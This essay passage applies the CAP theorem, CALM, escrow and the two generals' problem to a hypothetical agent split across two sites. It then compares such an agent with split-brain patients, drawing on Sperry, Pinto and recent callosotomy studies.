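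He regards the contrast in the right-hand column as the key result of CAP, but he isn't impressed by it. Brewer's informal version is intuitive but too vague to prove, while the formal version is provable but doesn't match what engineers care about, which is getting things done quickly. He concludes that "although the formal model may be true, it is not useful". He proposes instead measuring how a system's response time grows with network delay.

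The verdict is fair for an engineer with a real network, because the theorem gives no figures in seconds. But it is too harsh if the question is what a widely spread agent could ever guarantee, where the theorem gives a modest result that holds however good the engineers are. Suppose every site must act within some finite time, whether or not it has heard from the others, and nobody knows a limit on delay. If beliefs and plans behave enough like records for the result to carry over, such an agent cannot guarantee coherence, even over links that always deliver eventually. It can still guarantee that its sites will eventually learn of one another's changes.

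### Whether builders need it

Kleppmann would leave CAP to the history of the subject. Brooker (2024), who works on databases at Amazon Web Services, wants the same for a different reason in *Let’s Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities*. He accepts that partitions happen and that the theorem is correct, but thinks it is nearly irrelevant to almost everyone who builds cloud systems.

In Brooker's example, seven clients use a replicated service, and a network break leaves six of them on the side with a majority of the replicas. Those six can read and write with full consistency, while the seventh can read old data but cannot write. The system is unavailable under the theorem's definition, although most engineers and six of the seven clients would say it is working. Brooker adds that load balancers and the domain name system usually direct a cloud service's clients to working machines, so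 after a break they can send everybody to the majority side. A few clients see a connection drop and reopen. The Washington lecturer likewise concludes that consistency and availability are compatible under realistic failures, as long as a majority of nodes can communicate and clients can reach them.

Brooker notes that this rerouting fails if the partition also cuts off the clients. His examples include phones, environmental sensors and equipment in space, where somebody stepping into a lift or standing in the way of a laser can isolate a device. The device must then either accept changes and merge them later or refuse them. Brooker suspects that engineers in these fields rarely mention CAP because they take it for granted.

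An agent with distant sites may fall on either side of this line, depending on the decision. Brooker's remedy works for a customer who wants a contract, because the customer can go to East instead of West. But if West is looking after a dam and the water is rising, the problem can't be rerouted to East. For decisions tied to one site like this, Brooker's exceptions are a better guide than his general rule.

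He also complains that CAP covers too little, since linearizability applies to one object at a time and partitions are only one kind of fault. He is right, and this matters for agents. Messages can also arrive twice or in the wrong order, and a site that receives the instruction "buy another hundred" twice may buy two hundred, even without a partition.

Gilbert and Lynch see more practical value in the theorem, partly because they think a designer can weaken both guarantees, as some of the designs in their 2012 article do. They describe TACT, Yu and Vahdat's toolkit for setting how out of date each kind of data may be. In an airline booking system, a site can sell seats from an old count while the plane is nearly empty, because a few sales elsewhere do no harm. As the plane fills, the site needs a more recent count. Such a system sometimes uses stale data and, in a long enough partition,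 stops selling, so it is neither consistent nor available in the theorem's sense. It can still withstand more disruption before passengers notice than a system that always requires exact data.

Other designers divide the work so that each part gets the guarantee it needs. An online shop's basket can lose an update now and then, but its billing records have to be right. Gilbert and Lynch suggest that a local advertising service like Craigslist could keep Californian listings on the west coast and New York listings on the east coast. People browsing local listings would then get fast and consistent answers, and only those browsing the other coast's listings would be affected by the distance. An agent might similarly let East own the offers to eastern customers and West the offers to western ones, so that most decisions would need no agreement between the two.

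None of this requires an engineer to think in terms of CAP, but Shah's *A decade of CAP* argues for keeping it as a shared vocabulary. Shah says better formulations may exist, but they were marketed less successfully, and most working programmers still think about the trade-offs in terms of CAP. He adds that most of them have not fully grasped the proof, which weakens his case. In 2014, Brooker was less critical of CAP than he was ten years later. He considered it overrated but useful for teaching, and he found PACELC clearer but still vague about when a partition begins, such as whether one lost packet counts.

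The theorem leaves open how often a system will return a stale read or fail to answer a request, but The CAP FAQ sensibly advises caution. A single stale read breaks consistency, a single unanswered request breaks availability, and a system that handles millions of requests over its life has a good chance of meeting one or the other. Its designers should therefore know in advance which way it will fail.

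### Can better links get around the theorem?

*Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (Borrill, 2026) criticizes CAP's assumptions about the network. On ordinary Ethernet, the link doesn't report what happened to a frame of data after a machine sends it, so the software above has to infer this, usually from a timeout. Borrill traces this to the time when many machines shared one cable and collisions were normal. A direct cable between two machines has a fixed length and so a known delay. He argues that the uncertainty in CAP comes from a choice of protocol and that people have mistaken it for a law of nature.

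In Borrill's proposed system, Open Æthernet, each end of a link has a register, and the two ends bring their registers into agreement in fixed-length rounds. At the end of a round, either both hold the message or neither does. Each machine is wired to up to eight neighbours so traffic can go around a broken link, and Borrill expects the system to repair the most common faults within hundreds of nanoseconds. He distinguishes hard partitions, such as a severed cable with no way around it, from soft ones, in which a brief fault or slow repair only looks like a partition to the software. Open Æthernet is supposed to remove the soft ones. He concedes that hard partitions remain and that CAP is still correct under them.

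Borrill's claims about soft partitions depend on four assumptions that he states but does not prove. The most demanding is that both ends of a link always reach the same outcome, even when frames get lost or the link fails in only one direction. This comes close to the two generals' problem, in which two commanders can never be certain of attacking together because they can communicate only through messengers who may be captured. Borrill regards that result too as a theorem about one abstract model, but he still has to prove that his own system avoids the problem.

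He calculates that if each link fails with a probability of one in a million, a chain of ten machines splits with a probability of about nine in a million, and a three-by-three grid with a probability of about four in a trillion. He notes that the failure rate is hypothetical and that the calculation assumes links fail independently, which they do not when a fire or a power cut takes out a whole room. In the October 2026 revision, he also corrected his earlier claim that a mesh always repairs itself in one round, giving an example in which local rerouting sends messages around in a circle.

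The larger difficulty is that Borrill targets the asynchronous model, which is only half of what Gilbert and Lynch covered. With clocks and a known limit on delay, Corollary 1.1 no longer holds but Theorem 2 does, so Borrill's argument applies only to the corollary. Better links could give a system in practice what the time-out protocol achieves on paper, but they would not help in a real network break. *The CAP FAQ* says that people who claim to have beaten the theorem have not done so, but that they may have designed a system it hardly affects, and that this is good.

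The length of Borrill's rounds also limits an agent with distant sites. A round takes at least as long as light needs to travel along the cable and back. Light covers about 200 metres of glass fibre in a microsecond, so rounds of a few hundred nanoseconds are possible only between machines a few tens of metres apart. Between London and New York, a round would take at least 56 milliseconds, more than a hundred thousand times as long. The two sites would have to wait that long to be sure of each message, even if the cable never failed.

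## Must an agent cut in two choose between acting and staying coherent?

Even a complete loss of contact between two sites doesn't affect most of an agent's decisions. When West orders paper for its own office, it doesn't matter what East decided that morning. The CAP theorem is a problem only for decisions that meet several conditions at once, and an agent can avoid the problem by making sure one of those conditions doesn't hold.

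### When West has no safe option

Suppose that an agent's sites are in the same position as nodes, as the mapping from databases assumes. West must then choose between acting and staying coherent if four things are true of a decision:

1. Somebody on the other side of the cut may change the record that the decision uses.
2. The right act depends on the record's latest value.
3. The act has a deadline.
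4. The cut lasts past the deadline.

When the deadline comes, West has heard nothing and, as in the CAP proof, cannot tell whether East has withdrawn the offer. West would be wrong to sign if East has withdrawn it and wrong to refuse if East has not, and staying silent would miss the deadline. Kleppmann pointed out that a system can escape this choice by waiting until the break ends, but West cannot, because the deadline comes first. A break of an hour may be enough to cause this problem.

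Gilbert and Lynch need only one write on one side and one read on the other, so the first condition is stronger than necessary when it is stated, as it sometimes is, as "both sites may change the record". If only East can change the offer, West must still either wait or risk giving an outdated answer. West can answer at once if only West can change the offer, because its copy is then always current, or if nobody can change it. For example, if the agent had promised on Monday to keep the offer open until Friday, West could sign on Wednesday without asking anyone, but East would have to accept any rise in costs until Friday.

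The other conditions are just as easy to remove in particular cases. A customer who wants to report a damaged delivery does not care whether the offer stands, so West can record the complaint with an old copy of everything else. If a customer is content to hear next week, West can wait for the link. If the customer needs an answer by six and the link returns at four, West has time to ask. West doesn't have to predict how long the cut will last, because it can keep trying until shortly before six and choose only then. (If the deadline is ten milliseconds away, a working link between London and New York is no better than a broken one.)

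### Waiting, or letting the majority go on

The simplest way out is to delay the commitment, if the deadline turns out to be less firm than it looked. West can take the customer's order and card number, promise to confirm, and charge the card once the link is back. This records an intention without making a contract, and many customers will never notice the difference. The agent does lose the business of customers who needed a contract that day, and waiting doesn't help a site that looks after a dam while the water is rising.

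Majority rule, as in the quorum systems described earlier, lets three sites out of five carry on while the other two wait. An agent with only two sites gains nothing from it, because a majority of two is two, so losing either site stops the other too. Engineers usually add a third site that does little except vote. If East can still reach the third site, those two continue and West stops.

Majority rule has other drawbacks. A cut that splits five sites into groups of two, two and one leaves no majority anywhere, so the whole agent stops. Each site must also know the total number of sites to tell whether those it can reach form a majority. The rule also ignores where the urgent work is. If the cut leaves groups of three and two, the three sites that keep acting may have nothing urgent to do, while one of the two that stop is responsible for the dam.

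### Dividing authority before the cut

An agent with a budget of 100 units can let its East site spend 60 and its West site 40. Neither site has to ask the other before spending, because together they cannot exceed the budget. Database engineers call this method escrow. It replaces a shared count of the units left with a separate count for each site, which only that site changes, so each site's copy of its own allowance is always up to date.

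| Event | East may still spend | West may still spend | Units left in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| East spends 35 | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| West spends 30 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| West refuses a purchase of 20 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| The link returns and East transfers 15 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| West spends 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Escrow made the agent turn down a purchase of 20 units when it had 35, because the part making the purchase held too few of them. An agent with a single copy of the budget would have made the purchase, so this one is not fully coherent. It keeps a weaker guarantee, that it never spends more than it has, which is probably the one that matters most for a budget.

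To transfer allowance safely, East has to lower its own allowance before it sends the message, and West may raise its allowance only when the message arrives. If the message is lost, the 15 units are unusable until East sends it again, but the two sites can never both spend them. West also has to detect duplicate messages, or it will credit itself twice.

Escrow works for money, stock, fuel and anything else that comes in interchangeable units. The agent's only truck can't be divided, so one site has to have sole authority over it. The sites also have to agree on the split while they can still communicate, based on the demand they expect. If demand at West then exceeds its share, West turns customers away even when East has units to spare.

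### Changes that can arrive in any order

Some shared work does not need to be divided. Suppose East and West each keep a list of customers who have failed to pay. Both add names during the cut and combine the lists afterwards. The order in which they added the names makes no difference, and neither site has to take back a warning.

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two tasks in a distributed database to show which work a machine can do without waiting to hear from all the others. The first is detecting deadlocks, in which two transactions wait for each other and neither can proceed. Each machine has only some of the information about which transactions are waiting for which, so the machines share what they have. A machine can announce a deadlock as soon as it finds a cycle, because further information can only reveal more cycles. The second task is garbage collection,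 which means deleting stored objects that nothing refers to any more. A machine that has found no reference to an object must hear from all the others before deleting it, because one of them may have a reference.

Deadlock detection is monotonic, meaning that more input never removes anything from the output. Formally, a program *P* is monotonic if *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*) whenever *S* ⊆ *T*. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it for networks of machines that run database queries. "Consistent" here means that the outcome is the same whatever order the messages arrive in. This is weaker than linearizability because it does not require anyone's information to be recent, so CALM does not contradict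 CAP.

The proof needed to distinguish coordination from the ordinary movement of data. Ameloot and colleagues considered every way of spreading the data over the machines at the start, including putting all of it on one. If the machines must exchange messages however the data is spread, they are coordinating. The garbage collector coordinates by this test, because a machine that holds every reference still has to query the others to find out whether they hold any more.

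CALM also clarifies West's problem, because it shows that a site needs coordination when it acts on the absence of news. Suppose that a withdrawal is permanent. "Somebody has withdrawn the offer" is then a monotonic conclusion, since one message establishes it and no later message can overturn it. West can therefore safely turn a customer away once it hears of a withdrawal. But it can safely sign only if nobody has withdrawn the offer, and to establish that it must hear from everyone who could have.

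Programmers can sometimes rewrite a task to make it monotonic. Hellerstein explains that deletions from Amazon's shopping basket cause trouble if "add" and "delete" arrive in different orders at different machines. One remedy is to keep two lists, of items added and items deleted, both of which only grow. The machines must agree before clearing out the dead entries that build up in these lists, but they can do that in the background. Checkout is harder, because a late change to the basket would be lost. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of all its changes along with the checkout request, so each machine can check that it has received them all before it proceeds. If a cut keeps one of those changes from reaching a machine, that machine still has to wait for it. A monotonic program never has to retract an answer, but the answer may be incomplete when the deadline comes.

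In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein extends the theorem to tasks that allow several correct answers. His first example is an election in which three voters each cast one unchangeable ballot for one of two candidates. A machine that has received two ballots for the same candidate can announce the winner without the third. With one ballot for each, it can safely report that nobody has won so far. It can't safely report "no winner" as the final result until somebody closes the poll, because the third ballot could still decide the election. Hellerstein calls such a step a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out possibilities that no remaining answer covers. In his account, the purpose of coordination is to enforce commitments. An agent with three sites could let any of them make a purchase once two had approved it, but no site could treat the purchase as rejected just because the approvals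 had not arrived.

When several answers are correct, Hellerstein applies the test mentioned earlier, whether separate answers can always be reconciled as more input arrives. Two sites that map different routes through a network pass, because their maps can be combined. Two sites that choose which of two jobs to do first may fail, because they may choose opposite orders, and no later schedule can satisfy both. He uses this test to derive a more general version of the CAP theorem, in which a task can keep every permitted answer available and consistent during a partition exactly when it passes. A task that fails may still stay available and consistent if the sites give up some of the permitted answers. For example, if both sites know of both jobs, they can agree beforehand always to do the older one first, so that their choices match.

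Peter Bailis and colleagues devised a related test, invariant confluence, for databases that must obey a stated rule. Two copies start out identical and obeying the rule, change separately in ways that keep to it, and are then merged. If the merged copy always obeys the rule, the copies don't need to coordinate. The rule "the balance must not fall below zero" passes if customers can only make deposits, but fails if they can also make withdrawals. From a balance of 100, East can pay out 70 and West 60, each within the rule, and the merged balance is −30. Escrow fixes this by giving each site a limit it can check alone, so that East can pay out at most 60 and West at most 40.

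Ameloot and colleagues proved CALM for database queries, and it is not obvious that an agent's beliefs or plans are like those. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) brings the theorem closer to general use with a new proof based on a model of distributed computation. The theorem also depends on how the network behaves. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) reports that some non-monotonic tasks need no coordination when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast to one another. A likely reason is that the rounds themselves provide coordination, since a machine that knows when a round is over can learn something from silence, an advantage it loses in a cut.

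### Plans made in advance

Sites that share a plan can act together without communicating at the time. If East and West agreed on Monday to raise the price on Thursday at noon, and their clocks are synchronized, they will do so even if the link between them is down. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, note that processors can have shared information because somebody put it into them before they joined the system.

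A plan can also cover events that both sites will observe, such as a published exchange rate, but it cannot specify how West should respond to something that only East has seen. When East learns on Wednesday that costs have risen, it can either ignore the news or act on it and leave West following the old plan. A plan therefore keeps the agent coherent only until one site learns something that justifies changing it.

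The two sites can still agree in advance on what to do when they lose contact. Suppose West may sign only while it holds a lease, which is a permission from East that lasts one hour. West counts the hour from when it asked, and East counts it from when it replied, so West's hour always ends first if their clocks run at the same rate. To withdraw the offer, East stops renewing the lease and waits out its own hour. It then knows that West has stopped signing, even if none of its messages got through. The drawbacks are that East's withdrawal can take an hour, and that West has to stop selling after an hour without contact, even if East has changed nothing.

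### Acting now and repairing later

An agent that would rather risk a mistake than stop can limit the size of the mistake, as cash machines do. A machine that loses contact with the bank cannot know the true balance of an account, but it can still pay out up to a fixed limit, say 200 dollars per account. If an account holds 150 dollars and two isolated machines each pay out 200, the balance will be −250 when the link returns. The bank then charges a fee and asks for its money back. Escrow would have prevented the overdraft by requiring the two limits to add up to no more than 150 dollars. The bank's fixed limit allows overdrafts but caps the loss on each account at 200 dollars per isolated machine.

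Brewer calls this way of working partition mode. A site first decides that it is cut off, usually because a reply has not come in time. It then restricts its riskier operations and logs the rest. When contact returns, the sites merge their records and make up for any mistakes. For a bank, merging is the easy part, because withdrawals add up to the same total in any order. Kleppmann mentions a phone calendar that keeps accepting appointments in a tunnel. Two calendars are also easy to merge, but if they have meetings booked for the same hour, somebody has to apologise to the people in one of them.

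Making up for a mistake can require knowledge that the records do not contain. Hellerstein describes a shop that sells goods without checking the warehouse and sends an apology and a loyalty coupon when an item turns out to be out of stock. The coupon does not reverse any step in the program, so somebody had to work out what a disappointed customer would accept. An agent in West's position has the same problem. Once the link is back, both sites can record the offer as withdrawn, but the customer still has a signed contract. The agent must honour it at a loss or pay the customer to give it up, and it can do neither unless West kept a record of what it signed.

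The method therefore works only as well as the available remedies. Refunding a duplicate charge comes close to undoing it. Opening a dam's floodgates above an occupied valley has no remedy, so a site should wait for agreement first if it possibly can. The choice is harder when waiting could also do permanent damage, and no general rule from the database literature settles such cases.

### Two generals

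So far East and West have only had to avoid contradicting each other. Sometimes they must also act together, which is harder. Suppose East is to sell the agent's only warehouse while West buys a replacement, and either deal would be ruinous without the other.

The two generals' problem, which came up earlier with Borrill's links, has the same form. The computer scientist Jim Gray described it in 1978. Two generals' divisions are camped on two hills above a valley, with the enemy in between. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals start with no plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour but may get lost or be captured. Neither will attack unless sure that the other will too.

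General A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose some number of delivered messages did guarantee a joint attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the sender would have attacked even if it had been lost. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver would have attacked too, so the last message was unnecessary. The same reasoning removes each earlier message until none are left, and B would then have to attack without ever having heard of the plan.

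Halpern and Moses trace the failure to a lack of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. They prove that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge between them, and that each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, each participant would have to learn infinitely many new facts to reach common knowledge. If messages can get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages arriving. So no correct protocol ever lets the generals attack, even when every messenger gets through.

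Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee even the weaker condition that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. But the generals can coordinate with high probability. If each messenger has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, A can send ten and then attack, and B can attack if any of them arrives. A then attacks alone only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This calculation doesn't hold during a cut, which stops all ten together. East and West can settle their warehouse deals in this way if they accept a small risk, but an agent that insisted on certainty would never make the deals.

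The result resembles CAP, since both proofs rely on a site's inability to tell two histories apart. In the CAP proof, West cannot tell whether East has changed the record, and here the sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived. But neither result is a special case of the other. If every message eventually arrives but nobody knows how soon, sites that are willing to wait can keep a linearizable record. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals still cannot coordinate over such a link, even if they wait. The generals could coordinate without any messages if they had a shared clock and had already agreed to attack at dawn, but the problem assumes, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes, that they have no initial plan. With CAP, even a shared clock and an earlier agreement would not let West learn during a cut that East has just withdrawn the offer.

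### Ignorant or incoherent?

A critic might object that none of this is incoherence. West had good evidence that the offer stood, and it acted sensibly on that evidence. Its information was just out of date.

Halpern and Moses's framework lets us separate what West knew from what the agent knew. In it, a processor's knowledge depends only on its starting state and what it has observed since. By that standard, West did not know about the withdrawal and made no error in reasoning. But a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone with all its members' knowledge combined would know it. East and West together had distributed knowledge that the offer was gone, so one could say that the agent had the information and acted against it. The critic can fairly reply that distributed knowledge is a very weak kind of knowledge, since it may be unavailable to every part that has to act.

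The objection seems right for beliefs about the outside world, at least if each belief specifies a time. East may believe that copper cost 9,400 dollars a tonne at one o'clock, while West believes that it cost 9,000 at noon. Both beliefs can be true, and the agent is just unevenly informed. The objection is much weaker when the shared state is the agent's own decision or promise. If each site has promised the only truck to a different customer, the agent cannot keep both promises. They conflict even if they are dated and each site made its promise in good faith, without knowing about the other.

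The critic is right that such an agent need not be irrational. A person who forgets one dinner invitation and accepts another for the same evening is overcommitted, but we do not usually call them illogical. Faster messages, narrower powers for each site, or a more cautious rule about when to sign would help such an agent more than cleverer sites would.

Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for a site that knows it is cut off. After half an hour of silence, West can no longer treat "I have heard nothing" as "nothing has changed". It has to estimate the probability *p* that East has withdrawn the offer. If a good contract gains the agent *g* and an unwanted one costs it *l*, signing is worthwhile on average only when

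*p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, West should sign only while it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is below one in ten.

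## What do people with divided brains show?

The nearest thing to a real agent cut in two is a person whose surgeon has severed the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons still occasionally perform this operation, a callosotomy, on people with drug-resistant epilepsy to keep seizures from spreading from one side to the other. Afterwards each hemisphere can still take in information and move parts of the body, so it can stand in for a site. The match is rougher than the one between a site and a database node, since the hemispheres specialise in different things and still share a body and the deeper parts of the brain. But the cut is permanent, whereas Kleppmann thought that most partitions end.

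### What each hand could report

According to *A little history goes a long way*, Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, took up the subject because the operation seemed to affect patients so little. He worked first on cats and monkeys. In the 1960s he and his student Michael Gazzaniga turned to people, using the body's crossed wiring in their experiments. When a person looks straight ahead, whatever appears on the left goes to the right hemisphere. That hemisphere also receives touch from the left hand and controls it. The left hemisphere does the same for the right side, and in most people it also controls speech. By flashing a picture on one side, or putting an unseen object in one hand, the experimenters could give information to one hemisphere and then question either one.

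*Split-Brain*, a 2020 review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues from both sides of a later dispute, sets out the standard result. Patients could name a picture on the right or an object in the right hand. If the picture was on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the matching object with the left hand. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and could not explain why. Touch gave the same result in a test described in *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions*, in which a patient was tapped on opposite sides of the body at the same time. He found the spot on the left with his left hand but could not report it in words.

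In the terms used for East and West, the picture is a write at one site, and the question "What did you see?" is a read at the other. The hemisphere that controls speech answers from its own information without waiting to hear from the other one, so the textbook patient resembles a system that stays available and gives up coherence.

Such a patient may not even notice that information is missing. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman, TJ, who insisted that she felt nothing when an object was put in her left hand. The hand wasn't numb, because she could find touched spots on it without error. In another test, her right hand failed to arrange coloured cubes in a pattern, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied five patterns out of six. After half an hour of silence, West can suspect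 that the link is down, but TJ's answers showed no such suspicion. "I feel nothing" is also the right answer when no touch has occurred, and her left hemisphere apparently could not distinguish an absent touch from a missing message. The CAP proof relies on the same problem, since a node can't tell whether a message was lost or never sent.

### Hands at odds

Sometimes the hands act against each other. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. They experience this as a misbehaving limb and don't report a second person inside them. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such conflicts, known as alien or anarchic hand, may occur mainly soon after surgery. According to *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects on resting state subnetwork integrity*,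 several of the syndromes that follow a callosotomy can improve without treatment, for unclear reasons.

When a person's two hands pull at different shirts, the conflict is obvious at once because there is only one body to dress, whereas East and West could promise their one truck to two customers and not find out for a week.

In everyday life the patients seem ordinary and say that they feel unchanged, although nobody has observed them systematically and in detail outside the laboratory. This may be because both hemispheres hear the same conversation and, as the eyes move, see the same room, so their information probably seldom differs for long. Laboratory tests produce contradictions by giving the hemispheres different information. Similarly, two sites that recorded the same events could agree for a long time without exchanging a message.

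### Messages that go round the cut

The hemispheres also communicate by cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere causes a movement or other bodily signal that the other can pick up. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, suggest that the signal may be a slight movement of the eyes or face that no observer would notice. In a visible version, experimenters flashed a digit on Joe's left and trained him to guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues caution that Joe may have known the answer all along and only had trouble finding the word.

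Another patient, LB, could say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left, but he took steadily longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". When LB and a second patient had only two numbers to choose between, they still needed 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name one on the left than one on the right. The experimenters couldn't tell whether the signal travelled through tiny muscle movements or through deep parts of the brain.

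Cueing is therefore a slow link with little capacity, and it works best when both hemispheres already know the possible answers. Where a patient can use it, the cut is not a partition in the theorem's sense. One of the four conditions for a forced choice then fails, as long as the question can wait a fraction of a second. But a signal can cross without the hemispheres combining what they know. When experimenters showed a patient "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but he never drew a hot dog.

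### Can either hand answer for both sides?

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the textbook account in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed complete cuts. Like earlier patients, these two could not compare things shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could tell that something had appeared anywhere in the field and, well above chance, report where it was, how it was tilted and what it was. They did this equally well with the left hand, the right hand or speech, even on trials where they felt highly confident. The researchers concluded that the cut divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

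De Haan and colleagues give the example of a patient who was better at matching pictures to one another when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right, whether he answered by hand or aloud. They regard it as settled that all patients tested so far can detect and locate things across the whole visual field. When patients in the 1960s said "nothing", they may have meant that they could not say what they had seen.

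Volz and colleagues replied that one mind in control isn't the only explanation. Deep connections that surgeons leave intact could carry rough information about location, each hemisphere can steer either arm well enough for simple pointing, and cueing could explain the remaining results. They note that in one of the experiments, when the hand or voice belonged to the "wrong" hemisphere, the patient could report where a thing was but not what it was. Cueing would produce this result, since a glance can convey a position more easily than an identity. Pinto's team had answered that hands on the wrong side were not measurably slower. Volz and colleagues point out that the patients had years of practice, and that the study gave no response times for spoken answers, where a delay would have been most informative.

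The confidence ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient called DDC was very poor at matching two things across the midline but still very sure of his answers. He could combine the two sides only when the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time.

Results from newer patients have favoured the older account. Bekir and colleagues tested three people with complete cuts and found that all three failed when a task had to cross between hemispheres, with no sign of unified control. Michael Miller told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) that some of these German patients later did a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and again showed no sign of unified control. At the same session de Haan defended the 2017 results but concluded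 only that the cut does not "necessarily" create two agents. Both teams' observations may be sound, because the 2017 patients had their operations decades before testing, and Pinto's team allowed, as Discover magazine noted, that such patients may develop ways to reconnect the two sides. Bekir's three patients were at most three years past surgery.

### A centimetre of fibre

The German group also includes a man, BT, whose surgeon had meant to cut the whole callosum. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, the surgeon stopped because an artery was becoming congested. About a centimetre remained at the back, in the splenium, which mainly links the visual areas. Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others.

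| Correct answers | BT (1 cm left) | NR (full cut) | TJ (full cut) | LJ (full cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a touch, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating it with the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

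BT showed no sign of a divided brain. The counts are small, partly because the researchers stopped when patients became frustrated, and NR's three left-hand objects narrowly missed beating chance. But TJ's result is fairly clear: he got 4 out of 30, when guessing would have given 7 or 8.

Brain scans showed the same pattern. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (*PNAS*, 2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured which brain areas were active together while patients rested. They compared six patients with 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025) in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. In the four patients with complete cuts, activity on the two sides was largely no longer synchronised. The other two, one with 62 per cent of the callosum left and BT with about 10 per cent, had nearly the same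 activity patterns as the healthy adults. Miller's team saw signs that signals from the front of BT's brain took an unusual route towards the back, where the remaining fibres cross.

This is consistent with the CAP theorem, because the proof concerns whether a message gets through, not how much the link can carry. One bit is enough to tell another site that an offer has been withdrawn. An agent with a narrow link, like BT's, can stay coherent if its sites send each other only what matters, but a single patient can't show how little communication is enough. The researchers first tested BT nearly six years after his operation, so they don't know whether he had difficulties early on. Other patients with only the splenium left, tested within months of surgery, failed some tasks and passed others.

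At the 2026 symposium, Christof Koch used integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, to argue that there is a sharp limit between one mind and two. On this theory, one mind becomes two when the surgeon cuts some particular fibre. BT's results are compatible with that, but the patients who failed only some tasks suggest that behaviour, at least, can become divided by degrees.

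The deeper connections between the hemispheres can't replace the callosum. All the patients in Bekir's study had kept them, and only BT performed normally. Simulated cuts in healthy brains, reported to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025), also suggest that these pathways can't sustain widespread co-operation between the hemispheres. But because they remain after the operation, it isn't a clean experiment on a partitioned mind.

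### One mind, two, or one that changes sides

Volz and colleagues believe that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. Besides the naming experiments, they cite two in which the cut gave patients an advantage that people with intact brains lacked. In one, patients could remember two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, while people with intact brains could not. In the other, patients searched a display about twice as fast when it covered both sides as when it covered only one. If there are two streams, TJ didn't contradict herself. Two agents in one body each acted on the information they had, and they were incoherent only as a pair.

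Other work also suggests that staying connected has a drawback. In *A causal role for the posterior corpus callosum in bimanual coordination*, researchers used an anaesthetic to block the splenium fibres between two brain regions involved in reaching. Movements began sooner, and reaches to two separate targets had fewer errors. But when both hands reached for the same target, they were less well synchronised.

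On the rival view, which *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited* (Pinto, de Haan and Lamme, 2017) calls "conscious unity, split perception", one agent experiences both sides but can't combine them. De Haan and colleagues compare this to a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. If they are right, a patient who says "nothing" and then draws the hat has acted against his own experience, and ignorance would excuse him much less than it excused West.

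The philosopher Tim Bayne has proposed that the patient has only one stream of consciousness at a time, which switches between the hemispheres like a lock they pass back and forth. The hemispheres could not consciously make conflicting decisions at the same moment, though the one that had just taken over might act on old information. Passing the lock requires a message, so Bayne's account seems to need a link between the hemispheres that survives the surgery. Holtzman and others found evidence of such a link. Both hemispheres appeared to share a map of space for directing attention, which might explain why they don't compete constantly.

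Thomas Nagel doubted that split-brain patients have any whole number of minds. Elizabeth Schechter and others have explored the possibility that a patient contains two agents who share some experiences and decisions but not others. People used to databases will find this the least strange account, because a database can keep all copies of one record strictly consistent while letting copies of another diverge.

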